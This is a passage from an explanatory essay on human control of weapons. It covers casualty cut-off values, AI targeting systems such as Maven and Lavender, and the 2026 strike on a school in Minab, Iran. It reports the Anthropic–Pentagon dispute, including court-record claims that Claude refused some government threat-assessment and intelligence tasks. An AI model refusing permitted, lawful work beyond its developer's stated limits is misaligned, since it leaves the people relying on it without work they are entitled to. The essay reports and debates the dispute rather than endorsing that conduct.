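| Article 36's demand (2013) | A person, for each attack | Target, weapon and surroundings | No | Not directly |
| Department of Defense directive (2023) | Commanders and operators, at an "appropriate" level | No fixed list of facts | Yes, inside the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon |
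| JSP 936 (2024) | Responsible people throughout the system's life | The system and its outputs, as far as the role requires | Yes, inside the ministry | Yes |
| NATO principles (2021) | People with clear responsibility, at no fixed moment | Outputs that they can understand and trace | No | Yes |
| ICRC position (2021) | The user, before and during an attack | The weapon's likely effects | No | No |
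| CCW experts' text (2026) | People, possibly before the weapon selects a target | The weapon's use and anticipated effects | No | No |

### One strike under each standard

The earlier example of the house shows how much depends on what each standard covers. Software scored the house as a suspected weapons store because of displaced families' cars, and an officer using old population figures approved the strike. Suppose an aircraft then dropped a guided bomb on the house.

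The strike probably meets the American directive. The bomb attacked a target that a person had selected, which makes it semi-autonomous at most, and it went where the commander intended. An investigator could still ask whether the officer used appropriate care. The American remark about reflexive approval would apply to someone who clicked without reading, but this officer read the information provided and followed the procedure.

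The ICRC's position and the CCW text do not apply, because a person intervened between the recommendation and the attack. China's proposed ban would not apply either, and Russia would leave the question to the state that carried out the strike.

The British rules cover the software, and the strike appears to fall short of them. The officer did not know what had raised the score or how old the population figures were, and so probably did not understand the output well enough to act on it. The strike also appears to fall short of NATO's principle that outputs be understandable and traceable, though nobody outside the armed force could enforce either text. It does not meet Article 36's original demand either, because the officer lacked accurate information about the surroundings. In any case, the law of war requires doing everything feasible to verify the target, and a court would ask whether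 checking for new residents had been feasible.

If the software instead launched the strike itself unless the officer objected within thirty seconds, it would be an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. The Pentagon would normally have had to put it through senior review, and the CCW text would apply. The ICRC's proposed restriction to objects that are military by nature would rule out the attack, since a house is not one. But the officer would have the same screen and the same stale data in both versions. Requiring approval is worthwhile because it gives the officer a real chance to refuse, but it provides none of the information that would have justified refusing.

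### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a software contract dispute over human control reached the American courts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept all lawful uses.

*Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article from the conservative news site PJ Media, summarizes the arguments of Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic maintained that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. The Pentagon replied that commanders could not depend on a model that might refuse a lawful task during an operation. According to the court record, Claude refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents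 and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic had built a version for national security work, Claude Gov, but kept both restrictions.

The dispute worsened after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the company placed in the record media reports identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

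Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held unlawful one designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her decision, which found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

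On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers "any person" who might manipulate a technology to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and therefore manipulates how it works. The court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under this law. It also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public advocacy of AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier who openly enforces stated restrictions is not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

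Both rulings were in force after the September decision. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic told reporters it was considering all options, including further review.

The appeals court had to decide what counts as a supply-chain risk, and its ruling sets no standard for how much human control a weapon needs. But the case shows that Anthropic's contract was stricter than the government's own rules. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" can include them. The Pentagon fairly objects to a private company deciding what a military may do in a war. Anthropic's best reply is that the maker of a model knows its failures well and should not have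 to sell it for a purpose the maker considers unsafe.

### Systems that only advise

Critics of the whole debate object that a ban on full autonomy does not restrict advisory systems. Anthropic's terms are an example. According to RedState, the company allowed the military to use Claude for purposes including weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. A model that analyzes intercepts and ranks houses as targets for an officer to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon, and if the houses are abroad, it is not domestic surveillance either.

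One reason to draw the line at full autonomy is that removing the person removes the last chance to notice an error. Another is that a treaty needs a boundary states can recognise, and a rule for everything that influences a targeting decision might have to cover maps and spreadsheets. Defenders of the present arrangement can add that the law of war already binds the officer who approves a strike. But it also binds the users of autonomous weapons, and most states still want specific rules for those.

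Some non-binding texts do cover software that only advises, including NATO's principles and a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. The declaration calls for people who use such systems, or approve their use, to have enough training to understand the systems' limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Signatories do not have to show outsiders that they have provided the training.

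Article 36 now treats AI targeting as a problem distinct from autonomous weapons. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist. They want these rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results, and let people refuse the military use of their personal data. They argue that the pattern so far is more attacks with little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits for civilians should not outweigh this pattern.

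The CSIS report on the directive instead suggests treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS is at least as interested in making the technology useful to the armed forces as in restraining it. Still, if the updated directive adopted this definition, the program that scored the house could fall under the Pentagon's weapons policy even though an officer approved the strike.

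Each proposal would be hard to apply. A halt would stop tools that might help analysts avoid civilians, and states that will not accept binding rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept a halt. It is difficult to prove what the "primary basis" for a decision was when every file contains an officer's approval, because the armed force can always reply that the officer weighed other evidence. The disclosure rule seems the most practical part of Guyot and Moyes's proposal. If investigators knew which data raised the score and what the officer saw before approving, they could begin to judge how much of the decision was the officer's own.

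## Setting the limit on expected civilian deaths

An officer's superiors may decide in advance how many civilian casualties the officer can accept in a strike without asking them. American forces used such a limit, called the casualty cut-off value, until the Pentagon removed it from doctrine in 2018. The value determines who has to approve a strike, though journalists often describe it loosely as the number of civilians a commander may kill.

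### Who may approve

The most detailed public account of how this limit is set is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for all the American armed services. Under it, the president or the defense secretary sets the limit on expected civilian deaths for an operation through the rules of engagement or other guidance. If neither does, the head of a combatant command, such as Central Command for the Middle East, may set one that is consistent with the law of war and national policy.

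Staff compare a strike with the cut-off only at the fifth and last level of the estimation procedure. They usually get that far because no choice of weapon, fuse and aiming point keeps nearby civilians outside the danger area. They then produce a casualty estimate, which has one of two results:

- If the estimate is equal to the cut-off or lower, they rate the strike "5 Low", and a commander with delegated authority may decide on it.
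- If the estimate is higher, they rate it "5 High", and it goes to the defense secretary or the president unless orders have delegated that authority too.

Staff make separate estimates for day, night and special events. Suppose the cut-off is five, and the estimate for a factory is twelve by day and two by night. The strike is then rated 5 Low with the restriction "night attack only", and the local commander can approve it. The cut-off therefore gives staff a reason to look for a time when fewer people are present.

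The rule has large gaps. It applies to each target separately, so a hundred strikes estimated at five casualties each would all pass a cut-off of five, although together they could be expected to cause 500. The procedure does not cover tank guns, or aircraft cannon and rockets up to 105 millimetres, and it does not restrict self-defence, including the defence of troops in contact with the enemy. The Joint Chiefs also told commanders not to treat the procedure as the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target.

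### Why the cut-off does not settle legality

The Joint Chiefs wrote that the procedure allows policy limits beyond what the law requires and does not change a commander's legal obligations. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, an anonymous former senior military lawyer called the cut-off "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", rather than whether it may go ahead.

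With the same cut-off of five, a local commander may approve a strike on a lone sentry with an estimate of four civilian casualties. But four casualties would very probably be excessive for one sentry, making the strike unlawful. If the estimate for a strike on a headquarters directing a major offensive is twelve, the local commander must refer it upward, and the defense secretary might lawfully approve it because the military advantage is so large.

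A limit of zero expected civilian deaths is stricter than the proportionality rule. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped design the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Defense Daily that a zero standard "far exceeds the standards of international law".

The cut-off also limits only the harm that people expect. However low it is, commanders do not have to refer a strike to a higher authority if the estimate leaves out the civilians in the building. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers from the jihadist group Islamic State. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside and would have refused if he had.

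### Where the numbers came from

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a Predator drone cell in 2001, told Defense Daily how the limits began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking from his house to his car in Kandahar. Gersten was sure the four people around Omar were bodyguards. A lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida said nobody could prove it and stopped the strike, and Omar drove away.

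Some months later, according to Gersten, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. A general with a limit of six who saw four possible civilians could then strike without a lawyer second-guessing the decision. This is one participant's recollection, and he clearly resented the lawyer. But if he is right, the limit was first meant to free commanders to strike, although many people now see it as a protection for civilians.

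### The known values

The United States normally classifies its cut-offs, so the published numbers come from a few documents and from officials, most of them anonymous. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) relied on six serving defence officials and a recently retired officer, all unnamed.

| War and period | Reported cut-off | Source of the figure |
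|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Documents released by WikiLeaks, according to BuzzFeed News; Defense Daily gives the same figure |
| Iraq, surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | The retired officer in Military Times |
| Iraq, after 2010 | 6 | BuzzFeed News, as a reported figure |
| Afghanistan, surge of 2010 | 9 | The retired officer in Military Times |
| Afghanistan, during the surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News, without a clear source |
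| Islamic State, March 2015 | 0 | A declassified Pentagon report, quoted by BuzzFeed News |
| Islamic State, from late 2015 | Up to 10 in several areas, sometimes more | Serving officials in Military Times |
| Iraq, about 2016 | 5 | Other press reports, cited by BuzzFeed News |

The figure of zero has the best support. The declassified report concerned a strike on an Islamic State checkpoint at Hatra in northern Iraq, which probably killed four civilians, including a child. It gave the standard as "NCV = 0", and Gersten separately recalled that his headquarters "ran zero for the longest time". BuzzFeed News wrote that the strike had violated this cut-off, but four deaths do not prove a violation, because the cut-off applies to the number of deaths the staff estimated beforehand.

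The two figures for Afghanistan differ, but both could be right, because cut-offs can vary by force, operation and kind of target. Neither outlet gives enough detail to check. A single number for a whole war may also be misleading. Gersten said the cut-off was 30 for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander, so the 30 reported for Iraq in 2003 may have been the highest of several cut-offs. The figures also may not all count the same thing. "Casualties" normally includes the wounded, but Military Times uses that word in one passage and "deaths" in another.

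### The change of 2015 and 2016

At first in the war against Islamic State, the head of Central Command had to approve any strike that might harm civilians. Colonel Steve Warren, a coalition spokesman, said this authority had passed to the commander of the task force running the campaign or to his deputy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. He called the change "incremental".

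The other change was to the number of civilian casualties that commanders could accept. The evidence for it is weaker because every official who described it to Military Times was anonymous. They said that the task force commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, had received more authority in autumn 2015. Before then, civilian casualties had been acceptable only in very limited cases. Afterwards, there were several areas where commanders could accept up to ten. An area might be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only hours. The White House still had to approve the riskiest strikes. Defense Daily dates the loosening to the end of 2016, but Military Times had described it in April of that year, so the later date may refer to a further change.

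Gersten was MacFarland's deputy for operations and intelligence at the time. When a strike seemed likely to need a value of 14 or 15, he called General Lloyd Austin, who then led Central Command, sometimes in the middle of the night. Gersten said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. Gersten may have called only about strong cases, or the referral may have become a formality. Referring a decision to a senior officer provides a check only if that officer examines the case and sometimes refuses.

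### What goes into the choice

The limit depends most openly on the value of the target. The officials in Military Times described a sliding scale on which a strike could put more civilians at risk if it stopped Islamic State from causing greater harm. The limit also depends on location, since it can be zero for a machine-gun post in the desert but not for the same gun in a crowded city.

Politics also affects the limit. Nick McDonell wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2017) that it varied from region to region for political reasons. The retired officer in Military Times also cited the local population's sensitivity to a foreign military presence. BuzzFeed News attributed the low limit in Afghanistan to Washington's fear of a backlash. Allies can also push the limit down. The Joint Chiefs gave the sensitivities of foreign partners as an example of a policy limit that goes beyond what the law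 requires.

The Joint Chiefs describe a balance between the risks of failing in the mission, losing one's own forces and harming civilians. If staff restrict the weapon or recommend a direction of approach to protect a nearby building, the aircrew may have to fly closer to enemy defences, or the bomb may fail to destroy the target. A low cut-off encourages such restrictions, so a government worried about losing its own forces has a reason to set a higher one.

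The limit can change with the phase of the war because the purpose of the fighting changes. The reported limit for Iraq was high during the invasion, when American forces were trying to defeat an army quickly, and lower in later years, when they depended more on the goodwill of Iraqis. The loosening of the limit in the war against Islamic State coincided with a plan by the defense secretary, Ash Carter, to recapture Ramadi, mount more raids on the group's leaders and put pressure on its capital, Raqqa.

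Only some of these considerations belong in a proportionality judgement. The law allows an attacker to weigh the military advantage of destroying a target, but not to treat a civilian's death as less serious because the local population is unlikely to protest. A cut-off based on both military advantage and the likelihood of protest cannot show how much harm the people who set it considered proportionate. If the target's value has already raised the cut-off, the approving commander must not treat a low rating as proof that the target is worth the deaths.

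### Removal from doctrine

The Pentagon removed the cut-off in the next version of the estimation instruction, which is classified. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the department had stopped using cut-off values in 2018 because "we did not find them to be either effective or useful".

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who later advised the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argued that the cut-off served little purpose because the military did not check its predictions against the number of people who actually died. An estimate of four deaths would fall below a cut-off of five, but without such checks nobody would know whether the estimate was accurate.

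Garlasco says that the cut-off was replaced by *civilian harm mitigation*, a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation, payments to victims and lessons for the next operation. This covers much more than a single number did, but it does not specify when expected harm is too high for a local commander to approve. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2018 targeting manual, commanders still refer a strike to a higher authority when the expected damage exceeds the theatre's criteria, but those criteria no longer have a standard numerical form.

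In 2021 it was still unclear whether a new Pentagon policy on civilian harm would bring back numerical limits or some other threshold. Even with the term removed from doctrine, a president or commander can still write a number into the rules of engagement for one operation, and those rules are normally secret. Outsiders cannot check the April 2026 targeting doctrine either, because it is unpublished.

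The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, publishes a report on civilian casualties from American weapons in 2025. It counts cases in which the department found it more likely than not that a strike had killed or injured civilians. The count cannot reveal a limit on expected deaths, because it records what happened rather than what the approving officer expected.

### European methods without a published number

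The French and EU methods also have five levels and move riskier decisions to more senior people, but neither contains a casualty number. Under *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), the French defence staff chooses an acceptable probability that a civilian will be injured or killed, for instance 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, which may differ for each theatre. This probability stays the same through the first four levels, while the restrictions on weapons increase. At the fifth level, planners can no longer hold the risk constant, and they present an estimate of the harm to a sufficiently senior decision-maker.

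A limit on the risk to each person protects everyone equally but, unlike a limit on expected casualties, does not account for how many people are at risk. If 20 people each face a 1 per cent risk, the expected number of casualties is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If 200 people face the same risk, it is 200 × 0.01 = 2. A 1 per cent standard treats the two strikes alike, whereas a cut-off of one expected casualty would require approval from a higher authority only for the second.

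The EU's version is the European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016). The plan for each operation names the lowest commander who may approve a strike at each level. If civilian harm seems unavoidable and exceeds what that commander may approve, the request goes to the next level of command and possibly to the Political and Security Committee, made up of member states' representatives. Each country that contributes forces also has a "red card holder", who can stop the use of that country's aircraft or weapons at any point. According to the concept, some contributors may regard civilian casualties as inevitable, while others might withdraw over them.

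The EU document distinguishes "5 Low" from "5 High" without defining the boundary. An operation plan may therefore contain an unpublished numerical limit, as may also be the case under the American rules.

### The case for a number

Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights before directing Human Rights Watch's Washington office, values the number mainly because officials who have to choose one before a war must discuss how much civilian harm they would accept. She thinks that without a number, or something like it, nothing forces that discussion.

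Chris Woods, who directed Airwars, thinks people who fight only from the air need a fixed check, because they often do not learn what their weapons do to a population, as soldiers who live among it do. A numerical cut-off also promotes consistency, because commanders in neighbouring sectors cannot each decide privately when a case is serious enough to refer. It also leaves a record, so an investigator who has the estimate, the cut-off and the name of the approving officer can at least establish whether the right person made the decision.

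Woods also told Defense Daily that there was "strong evidence" that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because governments tend to loosen the limit when they intensify a war. In November 2015, soon after the reported loosening, the coalition dropped 3,227 bombs on Iraq and Syria, more than twice as many as in November 2014. The extra bombing, the move into cities and the higher limit could all have contributed to any rise in civilian deaths in that period.

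### The case against, and the replies

Troops may come to treat a threshold for referral as a quota. BuzzFeed News reports that an intelligence official asked a special operations drone team how they decided when too many civilians were present. "As long as it's under 10," a soldier answered, "we're good to take the shot." The story comes from one unnamed source, but the mistake is plausible. Defenders can correctly point out that the 2015 instruction described the estimate as only one input to a commander's decision, but this defense would be more convincing if commanders also had to record, for strikes below the cut-off, why the military advantage justified the expected harm.

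Gersten objects that a numerical limit hides the moral judgement behind a strike. In his view, lawyers and others watching drone video wanted to quantify a judgement that commanders spend their careers learning to make. No number can replace that judgement, but a cut-off can identify the strikes that deserve a second opinion. The danger that a number will replace judgement is greater for strikes below the cut-off, because busy staff may stop thinking once the estimate falls under it.

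Others object to setting a number of acceptable deaths for a target. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that no legal table makes a tank worth two civilian casualties or a command post worth five. Yet a scale that allows 30 casualties around bin Laden and none around a junior commander does compare lives with targets. Supporters can reply that the proportionality rule requires this comparison anyway, and that without a number each commander makes it in private. This answers the general objection but not the complaint about politics. If the limit is lower where foreign troops fear a backlash, civilians with less political influence get less protection.

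Deptula objects on military grounds, arguing that a very low limit lengthens a war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. According to the retired officer in Military Times, planners identified seven headquarters buildings in Raqqa soon after the bombing of Syria began but left them alone because civilians were too close. A zero limit that the enemy knows about may also encourage fighters to keep civilians near them. However, a senior official can still approve a strike above the limit. Waiting for approval is still a problem, especially when a target is about to move, but a government can shorten the delay by having someone with authority available at all hours instead of raising the limit.

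Publishing the limit could help an enemy exploit it, but keeping it secret prevents the public from knowing how many expected civilian deaths officials have accepted in its name. Some of BuzzFeed News's sources complained that the Obama administration publicly suggested the limit was zero while privately allowing more. Releasing the limits after an operation would avoid much of the danger of exploitation and still let investigators compare them with what commanders approved.

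Garlasco's point about unreliable estimates is the strongest objection to the American system in practice. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to measure how well a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, a researcher who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, disagreed, saying that such measurement was both feasible and necessary given the differences he had seen between predicted and actual harm.

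But removing the cut-off does not solve this problem, because a commander who judges proportionality without a numerical limit still relies on the same estimate of how many people will be hurt. Woods said he might have been more relaxed about the removal if the military had tested its estimates and learned from its errors, but he saw no sign that it did. If the estimates are unreliable, the military needs to improve them whether or not it uses a cut-off. Until it does, a limit of five may allow many more than five casualties, or fewer, without the people who set it knowing which.

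## Finding and verifying targets with AI

A casualty limit covers the people near a target, so it depends on analysts identifying the target correctly. If they mistake a civilian for a fighter, or a school for a barracks, the casualty estimate will not include that civilian or the school's pupils. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction on estimating collateral damage noted that most incidents result from misidentified targets, so how software finds targets may matter more to civilians than the limit does.

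### From raw data to a queue of targets

Targeting software starts by combining data from satellites, drones, radar, phone networks, social media and informants. To do this, it must match records that refer to the same person or place. In the invented case from Airwars, a phone enters an area where the army tracks every phone, and telecoms records link its SIM card to Christo. If he had lent the phone to his brother, every later step would treat information about the two men as if it were about one person.

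The next step depends on the kind of target. To find objects, developers train a neural network on labelled images until it can mark trucks or missile launchers in new ones, or flag what has changed between two satellite photographs. To find people, a model searches for patterns it has linked to known fighters. Christo's file includes six calls to members of the enemy army and three sightings near one of its bases, but a taxi driver might have the same record. Israel's Lavender system also scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

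Someone has to choose the cut-off score above which the software treats a person or object as a possible target. The software can rank the candidates that pass, for example by military value or by how soon they may move, and queue them for analysts to confirm or reject. If the queue is longer than the analysts can work through, the ranking determines which candidates they review. War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes a "triage trap" in which software determines which options a commander sees. The commander can reject all of these options but cannot easily ask about the ones the software left out.

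### Maven and the language model inside it

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, radar and human intelligence in one program, where staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, including the munitions and fuel each would require. It can cut planning time from hours or days to minutes.

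Maven's speed is better documented than its accuracy. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for such software, and newer versions may do better.

Maven also includes Claude, the language model at the centre of the court cases between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Pentagon programmes that use or probably use language models, and says Claude became available on a cloud service for classified work, through Palantir and Amazon, in November 2024. Reports differ on what Claude does in Maven. Albergotti writes that it quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, and that language models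 are far from able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. War on the Rocks says only that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that Claude is present in Maven and works on documents, but not that it proposes targets. The reports may partly describe the same thing, since a summary can lead an analyst to a target that Maven then lists. A summary can also do harm without recommending anything. If it leaves out a line about a new playground, an analyst relying on it will not know that the building has changed.

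### The score cut-off and civilian harm

In a hypothetical example, an army uses software to score all 1,000,000 people in a region, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. With a strict cut-off, the software finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians. With a looser one, it finds 95 per cent of the fighters but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians.

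| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 19,400 |
| Total flagged | 36,700 | 47,900 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 26% | 41% |

Even with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, civilians make up a quarter of the list, because they outnumber fighters by more than 32 to one. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the strict setting as 98.7 per cent accurate, because it classifies 987,300 of the million people correctly, but most of those are civilians whom nobody suspected.

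Loosening the cut-off to give a commander more targets adds 11,200 names, of which 1,500 are fighters and 9,700 are civilians. About 87 per cent of the added names are civilians, a much higher share than in the list as a whole.

The general formula for the share of the list who are civilians is

f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp],

where p is the fighters' share of the population, d is the share of fighters the software finds, and f is the share of civilians it wrongly flags. If only 3,000 of the million people were fighters, the strict setting would flag 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians, and 79 per cent of the list would be wrong. An army that tests a cut-off in a district full of fighters and then uses it in a quiet one will make far more mistakes per strike, although nobody has changed the software.

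Defenders of such systems can reply that no army has to attack everyone on the list. Analysts review the candidates, and there should be fewer mistakes among those with the highest scores. If reviewers rejected half of the wrongly flagged civilians and none of the fighters, the strict list would shrink to 31,850 people, of whom 15 per cent would be civilians. Careful review therefore helps, but the looser cut-off gives reviewers twice as many wrongly flagged civilians to find. The looser cut-off also has a military justification, because the 1,500 extra fighters it flags might otherwise kill soldiers or civilians.

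Choosing between the settings means deciding how many civilians to put at risk for each additional fighter. The casualty cut-off involves the same kind of choice, and the published American rules specified who could make it. But an engineer might adjust a score cut-off to keep analysts supplied with work, without thinking of it as a decision about civilian deaths. The army also cannot easily measure its real false-alarm rate, because that requires knowing who was a fighter, which is what the software is meant to determine.

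### Identification, no-strike lists and old data

Positive identification should catch many of these mistakes. A score cannot replace it, because a score measures only how closely someone's records resemble those of known fighters. To confirm a target, a unit needs evidence that the score did not already include. In the Airwars case, the army sends a drone, whose software detects people loading large boxes into trucks and classifies them as military-aged males by their size and gait. This footage is weak as a second source, because it mostly shows that adults are moving boxes.

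Software can also compare every proposed target with the no-strike list instantly, and is less likely to miss a check than a tired officer. But it can only identify hospitals and schools that someone has entered on the list, so if a school is missing, the software will report no conflict.

Buildings also change use, so a correct identification can become wrong over time. Suppose that 1 per cent of the buildings on a target list become civilian each year and nobody rechecks them. After ten years, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, will have changed, leaving about 96 wrong entries in a list of 1,000. The 1 per cent is invented, but errors accumulate at any rate above zero. The date that matters is that of the evidence for a building's use. These errors are hard to see in a database because a file opened yesterday may rest on a photograph from ten years ago.

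### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to senior American officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

War on the Rocks calculates that this pace leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The arithmetic is right, but it gives the average time between strikes. Many teams work at the same time, and analysts had prepared files on fixed targets long before the war, so a given target may have received much more attention or almost none. For targets with prepared files, how recently the file was properly checked is more informative than the pace of strikes that day.

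One of the targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, its watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances were opened. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field on the asphalt, and it had had an online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to prepare the coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images.

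According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years, but nobody updated the database.

The missiles hit on a school day. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents said the announcement came half an hour or less before the strike. Many children were still waiting for their families. The Airwars (2026) record lists at least two missiles, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation spoke of two Tomahawks, and Just Security counted three. The time between impacts is also uncertain. A teacher who survived said it was less than a minute, but a Red Crescent doctor recalled that the principal had time to move children to the prayer room and call parents before the second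 missile hit that room. If the doctor is right, someone might have had a chance to stop the second missile. Just Security has called on investigators to establish whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts.

Counts of the dead have changed as families and officials identified the bodies:

- *Early press reports.* The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March. Iranian state media gave 168.
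- *The Minab prosecutor.* In April he reduced the Iranian figure to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child.
- *Airwars.* In October it listed at least 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and at least 95 wounded.

The early totals were probably too high, because about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified at first. The prosecutor works for one of the parties to the war, so Airwars, whose count is the best documented, looked for independent sources for each name.

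### What investigators found

A preliminary US military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and that the strike was a targeting error caused by outdated data. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, which does not have Tomahawks. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site.

The Pentagon has also carried out a full investigation, which officials described as nearly complete for months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Officials had already told Bloomberg that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated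 images and over-reliance on AI. Outsiders cannot compare this account with the evidence until the Pentagon publishes the report.

A United Nations fact-finding mission was more severe, concluding in September that there were reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible for an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It said that US forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. In its view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian and recklessly went ahead.

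Accounts of the preliminary inquiry do not mention the commander. Both explanations could be true, since planners might have attacked the base because of a report about the commander and included the school because of the old label. But they point to different failures, because old labels can be addressed with a better database, while someone needs to confirm a fresh tip about a person before the attack.

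Just Security, relying only on the preliminary findings, doubted that the strike was a war crime because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and a database error falls well short of that standard. It still thought the failure to verify the building violated the duty to take precautions, and it suggested prosecuting dereliction of duty under American military law if investigators could tie the failure to a particular person. Just Security and the UN mission disagree mainly about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime and how much the attack's planners knew.

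### The part AI played

There is no public evidence that AI chose the school, although early suspicion fell on Claude. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said the site would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list that American analysts had built over decades and Central Command maintained. They blamed the people who had missed the changes in the satellite images. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reported that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target.

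The later account from Pentagon investigators gives the software a larger, though less direct, role. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not warn them about the school. Zee News adds that there is no evidence of a malfunction. The two accounts are consistent if the human error was partly a mistaken belief about what Maven would check.

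Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It has a point, because no program can display a note that sits in a separate system. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt users to look for newer images. If the software did use outdated data, the institute would blame how people had configured it. Reportedly, the intelligence agency supplied the label and the officers expected Maven to check it, but Palantir, which makes Maven, says that this was not its responsibility. The tracing condition described earlier requires someone who both understood this gap and accepted responsibility for it, and no such person has been publicly identified.

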